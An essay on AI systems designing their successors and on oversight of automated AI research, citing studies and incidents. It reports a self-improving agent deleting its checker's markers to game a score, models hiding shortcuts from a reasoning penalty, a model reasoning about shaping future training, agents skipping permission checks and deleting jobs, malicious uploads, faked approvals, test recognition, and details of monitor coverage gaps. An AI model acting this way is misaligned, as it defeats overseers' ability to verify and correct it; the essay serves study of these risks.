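The Darwin Gödel Machine is the clearest case of an AI system that redesigns itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system improved on SWE-Bench and raised its score on a second coding test, Polyglot, from 14.2% to 30.7%. It gave itself a tool for editing part of a file instead of overwriting the whole. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. The changes still helped when the researchers switched the underlying model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-Bench tasks and the redesigned one 59.5%. Nobody had specified these improvements, but an experienced engineer could have suggested any of them.

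In a side experiment with a less welcome result, the researchers set the system to fix a fault in the underlying model, which sometimes wrote out an imaginary use of a tool, including the results of tests it had never run. Their software added markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool instead of using one. Each version of the agent received a score between 0 and 2, with the top score if the checker found no imitation and the model used tools throughout.

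Over 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing invented results from the text. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes. It had deleted the code that added the markers, so the checker found nothing even though the fault remained.

Zhang and colleagues had largely foreseen this. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They had told the agent not to change the markers and had hidden the checking code from it, because cheating was more common when the agent could see the code. Their foresight did not prevent the cheating, but it probably helped them recognise it. A developer who looked only at scores would have chosen the version that cheated.

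The system could not alter the procedure that chose which versions to build on, but some similar systems can. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can rewrite their own method of improvement. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that chooses versions by a measure of how productive their whole line of descent is. An agent that can edit its method of improvement has more ways to satisfy a score, and its designers have fewer fixed parts to rely on when predicting what it will do.

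### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Zhang and colleagues left the weights of the underlying model alone. Companies that train successors do change the weights, and they increasingly use older models to write the training data. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the way present models behave will strongly influence later ones. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found a route for such influence that nobody can see by reading the data, and named it subliminal learning. Their basic experiment had four steps:

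1. Instruct a model, the "teacher", to love owls, and have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers.
2. Discard any output that contains anything except numbers.
3. Train a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining sequences.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. When researchers made a teacher misaligned, it passed on some of its misalignment in the same way, even after they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the training data.

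Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical explanation. Let *t* be a small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and *s* the student's first step when it learns to imitate the teacher's outputs. For each training example *x*, a matrix *J*(*x*) converts small changes in weights into changes in output. If *η* is the size of the training step, then in a simplified case

*s* · *t* = *η* × Σ |*J*(*x*) *t*|² ≥ 0

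A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the examples are about. The argument depends on both models starting with the same weights, and the effect did not appear when Cloud's team paired models that had started with different weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that the effect requires shared starting weights.

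That claim now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, mostly using small models with 160 million parameters. They counted a run as a clear success if the student favoured the teacher's preferred animal more strongly than any comparison student did. The comparison students had learned from an unbiased teacher.

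| What teacher and student shared | Runs with clear success | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of their training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the same architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually weak, and the strongest examples often followed training so long that it damaged the student's command of language. Transfer was occasionally large, though, and the biggest gain among pairs that shared neither starting weights nor data order was 61 points.

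Several other things can stop or weaken the effect. Cloud's team found that shuffling the numbers mostly destroyed it in a larger model. In Tang and colleagues' small models, however, random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. Teachers and students taken from an early stage of training show little of the effect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found no effect in one model, Ministral, and nobody has yet identified why. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to a common shortcut, training a small add-on instead of the whole model, but Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights.

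These conditions matter to a company that builds a successor from the same starting model as its predecessor, because transfer is strongest in that case. Testing the older model first would help only partly. In one set of experiments by Tang and colleagues, teacher models with similar preferences passed them on to quite different degrees, depending on where the preference appeared in their own training documents. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models also pick up related traits, so a test for the teacher's exact trait can miss them.

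The usual safeguard for AI-written data is to filter out objectionable content, which works only if a student can't learn a trait that doesn't appear in the text. Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next word. Preferences still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Developers commonly use similar methods in the later stages of training.

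### Narrow training, broad change

Training can also spread a trait from one task to others within a single model. Early in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 example answers that gave the user code with security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) quotes an answer from one such model: "Humans should be enslaved by AI." Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Betley's team found the effect by accident and called it emergent misalignment.

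After the announcement, many people online said they would have expected the effect. The team had prepared for this by surveying researchers before publishing, according to Owain Evans, a team member quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*. He said the researchers, who did not know the results, did not expect them. The survey mixed the real results into a long list of possible ones, so it measured how likely researchers thought the effect was once someone had suggested it. It can't show whether some of them would never have thought of the effect unprompted, which would be unawareness.

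A year and a half later, the effect was partly predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal activity on each of 822 questions with its activity on the harmful training data, before it had trained on that data. The more similar the activity, the worse the trained model's answers tended to be. The distance between the two sets of activity had an average correlation of −0.73 with the "evilness" of the answers across 12 combinations of model and data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activity before training could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

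The correlation of −0.73 is for averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for a single question would be less accurate. The method also helps only developers who already suspect a problem with their data. *Position* (2026) describes models that gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time after being trained on harmless but odd preferences, such as unpopular tastes in art and music. An earlier study had found a rate of about 4% for models trained on insecure code. These low rates depend heavily on who judges the answers and how, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that even minor details, such as the length of the training examples, could change the result.

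Trials on small models may not reveal such effects either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models on thirteen sets of training data and found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility. An agent that tests a recipe on a small model, as in the example of the cheaper training recipe, could easily miss an effect that appears only in the full-sized one.

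Trying to fix a misaligned model by training it on good behaviour can make the misalignment harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model passed the standard tests almost perfectly. When they added an instruction resembling the original coding data, it again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight test questions.

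Insecure code is an artificial example, but agents that learn to write code often find ways to pass a test without solving the problem. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in late 2025 that a model that learned such tricks during training also became misaligned more broadly. When asked to write software to detect these tricks, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. This would be a serious fault in an agent whose job is to help build and test its successor.

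### A misapplied penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run contributed to no product. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

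If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

Researchers had predicted this. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model under pressure not to write about cheating learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. A month later Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* showed that models often don't mention in their reasoning what influenced an answer. But Google had not foreseen that its own software would apply the penalty in the wrong place.

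### A model that considers its successors

In October 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Apollo found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned unprompted about how its actions during training would affect later models. It appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

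In 2019, when no model could do this, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that a system with the wrong goal might behave well in training so that its developers would not change that goal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a report on joint work with Apollo, calls this general kind of pretence an expected problem. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a forum essay, notes that some models describe their successors as future versions of themselves. It also distinguishes between whether a model can explain the consequences of an action and whether that knowledge affects what it does. In GLM-5.3 it did, though rarely, and the model's intentions were apparently good.

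Xataka's *Z.ai entrenó GLM-5.3 para programar mejor* reports that the same model also surprised Z.ai by how quickly it got better at exploiting security flaws, though the company had deliberately included tasks about finding them. On one test of exploitation, it scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for the previous version. Both versions share the same base model, so all of the gain came from later training. AI helped design that training. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, writes that research agents turned tasks from real workplaces into practice environments for GLM-5.3. Nobody has shown that these environments caused either surprise.

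In 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also acted outside their test environments, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*.

### What people had named in advance

The table separates the kind of effect from the particular instance.

| Case | AI's part in the design | Had anyone named the kind? | Had anyone named the instance? |
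|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit, 1996 | Automated search produced the layout | Yes, Thompson hoped for it | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | An agent rewrote its own code | Yes | Nearly: the instructions forbade changing the markers |
| Subliminal learning, 2025 | A model wrote the data, in an experiment people designed | Apparently not | No |
| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | None needed | Most researchers did not expect it | No |
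| Google's penalty, 2026 | None reported | Yes, in 2025 | No |
| GLM-5.3's reasoning about later models, 2026 | Agents made some of the training tasks | Yes, in 2019 | No |
| GLM-5.3's skill at exploiting flaws, 2026 | Agents made some of the training tasks | Yes, Z.ai trained for it | Not how far it would go |

Only Thompson's circuit and the Darwin Gödel Machine clearly involve a machine as designer, and people had already described the kind of effect each produced. Subliminal learning and emergent misalignment, the two kinds of effect that surprised specialists, came from experiments that people designed. This doesn't mean that AI designers are safer, since the Darwin Gödel Machine worked on a narrow problem and its makers kept every version. Subliminal learning and emergent misalignment show how an AI-designed successor could acquire a trait that nobody chose, but they don't show that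 this has happened.

Sceptics can fairly reply that people's own designs also surprise them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because it flattered users excessively, which is almost the same result as the imaginary agent got from its cheaper training recipe. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. It had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update even though some of its testers thought the model's manner slightly off.

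The reply is strong against the claim that only AI designers produce surprises, but weaker once the number of changes matters. Suppose one change in a thousand has a serious effect that nobody foresaw. A team that makes 100 changes a year can expect such an effect about once a decade. If agents make 10,000 changes a year, each no more likely than a person's to have such an effect, the team can expect ten a year and would need to find them while the agents were making the next 10,000 changes.

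Nobody knows how often systems designed by humans or by AI have unforeseen effects. Developers publish the surprises they notice and find interesting, but rarely publish what they had expected.

### Predictions on record

A company could measure the rate of unforeseen effects by writing down its predictions before it trains a successor. It would choose pairs of changes to the same model, one proposed by agents and one by people, with similar aims and budgets. Before each training run, engineers and outside specialists would read the proposal and list the side effects they expected, with a probability and a test for each. The company could publish a digital fingerprint of the lists, which would keep their contents secret but let it prove later that nobody had altered them.

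After training, examiners who had not seen the lists would look for differences between the old model and the new one. The company would then calculate two scores. The first, the Brier score, measures how good the probabilities were. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome across the listed effects, where the outcome is 1 if the effect occurred and 0 if it did not. If an effect occurred, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 and a forecast of 0.2 scores 0.64, so lower scores are better.

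The other score is coverage, the share of the important effects that appeared on anybody's list. Effects that nobody listed would lower this score, whereas ordinary forecasting tournaments leave them out. If coverage were 70% for changes proposed by people and 50% for changes proposed by agents, that would be direct evidence that AI designers make effects harder to foresee.

Examiners will miss some effects too. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count fish, and their solution would work here. Suppose two teams of examiners work separately, and one finds 20 effects, the other 18, with 12 in common. The estimated total is

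20 × 18 / 12 = 30

The two teams found 26 effects between them, so about four remain undiscovered. If both teams tend to overlook the same effects, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

The company would also want to know whether a competent person could have foreseen each effect that nobody listed. Hindsight makes this hard to judge, as the online reaction to emergent misalignment showed. To get around this, the company could follow Betley's survey by mixing the real effects with plausible false ones and showing them to specialists who do not know the outcome. If the specialists rate the real effects no more likely than the false ones, they would have had little chance of foreseeing the real ones from what they knew.

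One successor would not be enough for a firm answer. Chance could quite easily produce a gap between 70% and 50% with 30 effects from each kind of designer, but would be unlikely to do so with 100 from each.

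## Whether people still understand what is being built

Engineers can predict the side effects of a change only if they understand it. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and use that understanding to control it, for instance by finding and rejecting faulty work. Under this definition, the engineer who approved the cheaper training recipe did not fully oversee it, because they had the power to stop it but had read only a one-page summary.

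### The need, the capacity and the gap

How much oversight research needs depends on how much work there is to check, how often it contains errors, and how much damage an error could do. Capacity is the amount that people could provide with their expertise, time and tools. Companies may provide less than that, because checking costs money or because staff get careless. The oversight gap is the shortfall that remains:

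oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Suppose a team's work needs 100 hours of checking a week, and the staff have time for 120 hours but do 90, leaving 10 hours undone. Then agents quadruple the amount of work, so it needs 400 hours of checking. Better tools let the staff do the equivalent of 300 hours, and they do 200. The company could truthfully say it was checking more than ever, since the staff's capacity and the checking they do have both more than doubled, but the shortfall has grown from 10 hours to 200.

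Chan and colleagues list ways in which automation could move the gap in either direction:

| | What narrows the gap | What widens it |
|---|---|---|
| Need | AI systems that make fewer errors than people | AI systems that make more errors or exploit their scoring; more code, experiments and decisions to check; larger jumps in capability from each decision |
| Capacity | Time freed from routine work; fuller records; better checking tools; constant monitoring, which human staff would not accept | Fewer researchers; loss of hands-on knowledge; results and errors that people find harder to understand |
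| Oversight achieved | Checks cheap enough to use everywhere | Haste; the habit of instructing agents without watching what they do |

Some changes both help and hinder oversight. Engineers who no longer write routine code have more time for checking, but they may spend it making models more capable, which increases the need for oversight. They also lose the practice that made them good at checking.

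### Ironies of automation

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explained why supervising a machine can be harder than doing its job. It dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than people, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. But a person's attention fails after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators also get out of practice, and they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

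Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. The leading AI companies still have this first generation of supervisors. Most of their senior engineers wrote code themselves until 2025, and one Anthropic employee told the company this year that it had been about five months since they last wrote any. If Bainbridge's account holds for software, supervision will look adequate for some years and then get worse as experienced people leave or forget their skills.

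Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested part of this account in randomised experiments published in 2026. They had 52 mostly junior developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on debugging questions, and debugging is the skill a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. Using the assistant did not make developers significantly faster on average. Participants who asked the AI for explanations, or otherwise kept thinking about the problem, learned much more than those who simply delegated the work.

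The experiments lasted about an hour and measured how well people learned something new, so they can't show how quickly an expert forgets. They suggest that the way people use AI matters as much as whether they use it. Accountability may matter too, since Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated systems more carefully.

### Longer changes, fewer comments

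Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield looked in public code for signs that people were paying less attention. Their paper, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, covers 2,135 AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review one another's proposed changes. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted only what happened in the eight weeks after each change was submitted, so that every change had the same amount of time to attract comments.

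The researchers identified AI's work by the traces that many coding agents leave, such as a signature in the description of a change. By the last quarter, 17% of proposed changes had such traces. The true share must be higher, because some tools leave no trace. The typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024.

The table leaves out accounts that submit changes in bulk. The last two rows follow from the study's totals.

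| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that another person reviewed | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines in a reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Review comments per line of code have fallen by more than half, but comments per change have fallen by only about a quarter. Most of the drop in comments per line therefore comes from longer changes. Reviewers still look at about the same share of changes as before.

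This would be a serious loss if every line needed the same attention. It would matter less if the extra lines were mostly automatically generated files, which the study also counted. Reviewers may also comment less because the code is better, or because an automated reviewer has already caught the obvious mistakes. And AI may not have started the decline. By October 2025, when traces of AI were still rare, comments on changes with no trace of AI had already fallen to 2.86 per thousand lines. Undetected AI use could explain some of that early fall, but nobody can tell how much.

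People reviewed changes from the 42 bulk accounts much less often. They reviewed about half of these accounts' accepted changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all accepted changes rose from about 5% to 15%. However, in projects that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of the bulk accounts' changes in June, so projects that joined later account for much of the fall. Bodkin and colleagues classified these accounts by volume alone and did not establish that they used AI.

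Open-source projects differ from AI companies, where colleagues can discuss a change in person without writing a comment. No leading AI company publishes figures on how well its staff understand what agents produce.

### Reports from inside the laboratories

Daniel Selsam, who helped develop Lean and now works on training methods at OpenAI, argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (Selsam, 2026) that "human researchers are losing the ability and the will" to own research that models drive. He adds, in a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another copy produces. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

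Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, presents much the same development as progress. In July he published a guide to the stages of adopting AI and placed Anthropic at the third stage, heading for the fourth. At the third stage, automated reviewers check the code and people step in only for exceptions. At the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands of them run at once.

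These are only a few people's views, and worried people have more reason to write statements. But Selsam and Cherny disagree about whether the change is good, which makes it more believable that both describe it accurately.

Data on how people use agents are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was succeeding at 76% of the company's most open-ended coding tasks without correction, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. Engineers may be correcting Claude less because it makes fewer mistakes, or because they notice fewer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission more often than beginners do, but also interrupt it more often. That is what one would expect from people who have learned when to pay attention,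 and it is evidence against the idea that trusting an agent always leads people to neglect it.

### A billion decisions

People who manage only the exceptions need something to find the exceptions for them. At Anthropic, other AI systems do most of this work. The company published figures for August 2026, which Mint and Soni of Reuters reported:

- About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time.
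- They made more than a billion decisions during the month, or roughly one per agent every 80 seconds.
- An online monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000.
- An offline monitor, which examines records afterwards, flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review.
- About 50 of the highest-priority cases reached people each week.

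The monitor blocked about 21,000 decisions in the month, or nearly 700 a day. People saw one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. The offline monitor flags one or two transcripts per thousand, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, so people saw roughly one in every one to two million transcripts it examined. Lermen's estimate of a trillion tokens a day implied that people would see only a tiny share of what AI systems produce, and this is already the case at Anthropic. The blocked decisions also show that Anthropic can stop an agent's action before it takes effect, which no company could do with every keystroke an employee makes.

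The low rate of blocked decisions does not show how much the monitors missed, because quite different situations could produce it. In each row of this table, an imaginary monitor blocks 21,300 of a billion decisions.

| | Harmful decisions | Blocked correctly | Blocked by mistake | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good monitor, few harmful decisions | 20,000 | 18,000 | 3,300 | 2,000 |
| Weak monitor, many harmful decisions | 200,000 | 20,000 | 1,300 | 180,000 |
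| Oversensitive monitor, almost no harmful decisions | 100 | 50 | 21,250 | 50 |

To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have to publish how many of the blocked decisions were harmful and estimate how many harmful ones got through. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would reliably catch only common faults. If reviewers read 3,000 and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand was faulty. Of 75 million transcripts a week, up to 75,000 could still be faulty.

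The number of cases that reach people is also a poor measure of trouble. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the company's report, says that the system also passed about 50 cases a week to people in an earlier period, from February to July. If the reviewers' available time determines that number, it will stay at about 50 whether the agents behave better or worse.

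### What the monitors did not catch

A company can check every action on one platform without checking every agent it runs. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists three measures that Anthropic uses for its monitoring: coverage, latency and the rate of escalation. In the period to July, the offline monitors examined every transcript of some kinds, but only 0.2% of ordinary internal traffic in which models used tools. At that rate, something would have to happen about 350 times to have an even chance of being sampled at least once.

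According to ai.rud.is, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" occurred in that thinly sampled traffic. The company's own arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher estimate out of caution.

In another incident, nobody was monitoring at all. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Staff found out when they noticed the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record of its actions to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

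Anthropic took more than two months to discover another mistake. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and the police called the delay unacceptable. The case shows that a harmful action can stay in a record for months before anyone looks, though it isn't evidence of how good the August monitor was.

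People caused the longest lapse. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse blocked nothing in the traffic of the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught. A later search of the records found no evidence of worrying misuse. Faults like this occur in complex systems even without agents, and a company whose agents change its systems every day will have more settings to lose track of.

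Outsiders have even less information. Anthropic described the specific weaknesses of its monitoring only in the unpublished version of the risk report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, also accepted that its redactions made METR's study of its research speed harder to check. He said that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are sensible, but withholding this information limits understanding to the people with the strongest commercial interest in continuing.

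### Better records and better reviewers

In some ways, developers can understand an agent's work better than a colleague's. An agent leaves a record of its reasoning, its commands and their results, while an engineer may not remember why they made a bad decision. Investigators can also rerun the agent from just before a decision, with one detail changed, to see what it does.

Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic's investigators edited the transcript to make this plainer, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still attacked. This experiment, which would be impossible in an inquiry into human misconduct, gave the investigators strong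 evidence that the model's stated belief did not fully explain what it did.

Automated review would have caught a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Very good engineers had made these mistakes, and their colleagues had missed them. Agents also do maintenance that people never get round to. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, in a system that no single person understood well to begin with, and cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, mainly because people find it hard to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind.

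Growth in volume could cancel out some of these gains. The typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024. If each line were as likely as before to cause an incident, and automated review removed a third of the bugs, the number of incidents would still rise to

8 × ⅔ ≈ 5.3

times its former level. To keep it constant, the company would have to prevent seven bugs in eight. The real increase is probably smaller than these line counts suggest, and many at Anthropic think that Claude's code is now about as good as people's. But a reviewer that catches a third of the bugs cannot by itself make up for eight times as much code.

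AI is also working on safety, not only on the research that creates the need for oversight. In one week of July, 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, which includes the study of what happens inside models. In research that AI led, the share was 12%. When work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability, so both figures are on the low side. They cover only a week, but they don't support the fear that automated research will neglect safety entirely.

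### Tests that models outgrow

People who can't follow how a successor was made can still test the finished model. But once models can do all of a test's tasks, it can't measure further improvement. In CORE-Bench, for example, models try to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. The best models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later.

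Suppose a test has 100 tasks. A model that fails one task in a hundred will get a perfect score 37% of the time, and a model that fails one in ten thousand will do so 99% of the time. A developer who sees two perfect scores cannot tell which model is which, even though one fails a hundred times as often as the other. The developer also cannot tell from the scores whether either model could do a task ten times as long.

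The tests that matter most for automated research measure how well models can work on their own. By the time of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, most of its tests of this kind no longer distinguished between its models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In August the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. It had to rely more on judgement and on signs such as the speed of its own research, which are harder for an outsider to check.

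Developers can write harder tests, but a task that takes an expert three weeks also takes a long time to write and check, and the next model may arrive before the test is ready. Tests of ability therefore have the same delay as assessments of effects.

### Tests that models recognise

Selsam worries more about models that know they are being tested than about tests that are too easy. He argues that developers are losing the ability to see how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Models will read the safety procedures and the code they run in, notice the traps researchers set for them, and behave well. Scores on alignment tests will then keep improving whether or not the models are aligned. Selsam thinks AI may already have reached the highest level of capability at which such evidence can be trusted.

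His argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model always passes a certain test, and a misaligned one passes with probability *q*. After a pass, the chance that the model is misaligned is

0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9)

If a misaligned model passes a test 20% of the time (*q* = 0.2), a pass reduces the estimated chance that a model is misaligned from 10% to about 2%. But if a misaligned model recognises the test 90% of the time, always behaves well when it does, and passes 20% of the time otherwise, it passes 92% of the time overall. A pass then reduces the estimated chance only to about 9%. More tests of the same sort add little, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

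Tests can still expose bad behaviour in capable models, even if a clean result is becoming less reassuring. A failure is informative because an aligned model would not have failed. In July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times using several models that had internet access and lacked their normal safeguards. In ten runs, models acted against real targets without permission. One model tried to add hidden malicious code to an open-source project and used a second account it controlled to fake approval for the change.

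How far Selsam is right depends on how often models recognise tests and how that changes their behaviour. In the examination of Claude Mythos Preview that Lermen cites, suppressing the internal signs of recognition made misaligned behaviour only modestly more common, so tests of that model still had considerable value. But the researchers could measure this recognition only by looking inside the model, since almost none of it appeared in the model's written reasoning.

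A model may also mistake a real situation for a test and do things it would otherwise avoid, or it may use the idea that it is being tested as an excuse, as Mythos 5 perhaps did on PyPI. Developers therefore can't assume that a model always behaves better in tests than in use.

Records of ordinary work partly address Selsam's argument, since an agent fixing a training run has less reason to think that someone is testing it. He would reply that such an agent still knows it is under human control. No experiment can safely show what a model would do if it were not under human control.

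### Signs of a growing gap

AI agents are certainly doing more work, and companies are putting more effort into monitoring it. Neither trend alone shows whether the gap between that work and people's understanding of it is growing, because that depends on how the two trends compare. Companies could measure understanding directly with audits in which staff explain their work without AI, but no leading company has adopted them yet.

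A company could measure control by hiding known faults among its agents' changes and counting how many its reviewers and monitors find. Suppose they find 160 of 200 this year and 180 of 200 next year, while the agents' output grows fourfold. The share they miss has halved, from 20% to 10%. But if natural faults are as common per change as before and as hard to find as the hidden ones, twice as many get through, so the company's oversight gap has grown even though its monitoring has improved.

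People can only hide faults of kinds they have already thought of. For other kinds, the best evidence is how real problems are discovered. For each one, the company could record whether a monitor, a person or the damage itself revealed it, and how long that took. If oversight is keeping up, monitors and staff should find a growing share of problems before they do harm, and the delays should get shorter. If more problems are discovered the way the deleted jobs were, the gap is growing, no matter how many decisions the monitors check.

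## What awareness of the consequences would require

A company that records how it discovers its problems may find that it often does so only after they have caused damage. Somebody will then ask whether the company should have known, a question courts were answering long before AI existed.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

In 1951 the crew of a tanker, the *Wagon Mound*, carelessly let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and did serious damage. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, ruled that they did not have to pay for the fire, because they could have foreseen only that the oil would foul the slipways.

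Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, the House of Lords showed how broadly a court may describe the kind of harm. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in, a lamp fell down the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded and severely burnt the younger boy. The judges held the Post Office liable because anyone could have expected a lamp to burn a child, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

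Courts also expect people to take cheap precautions and to find out about risks. The owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney fire sued separately and won in 1966. They had evidence that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a slight risk of fire, and the court held that a reasonable person does not ignore even a slight risk when removing it costs nothing. In 1932 an American court held the owners of two tugs responsible for losing barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

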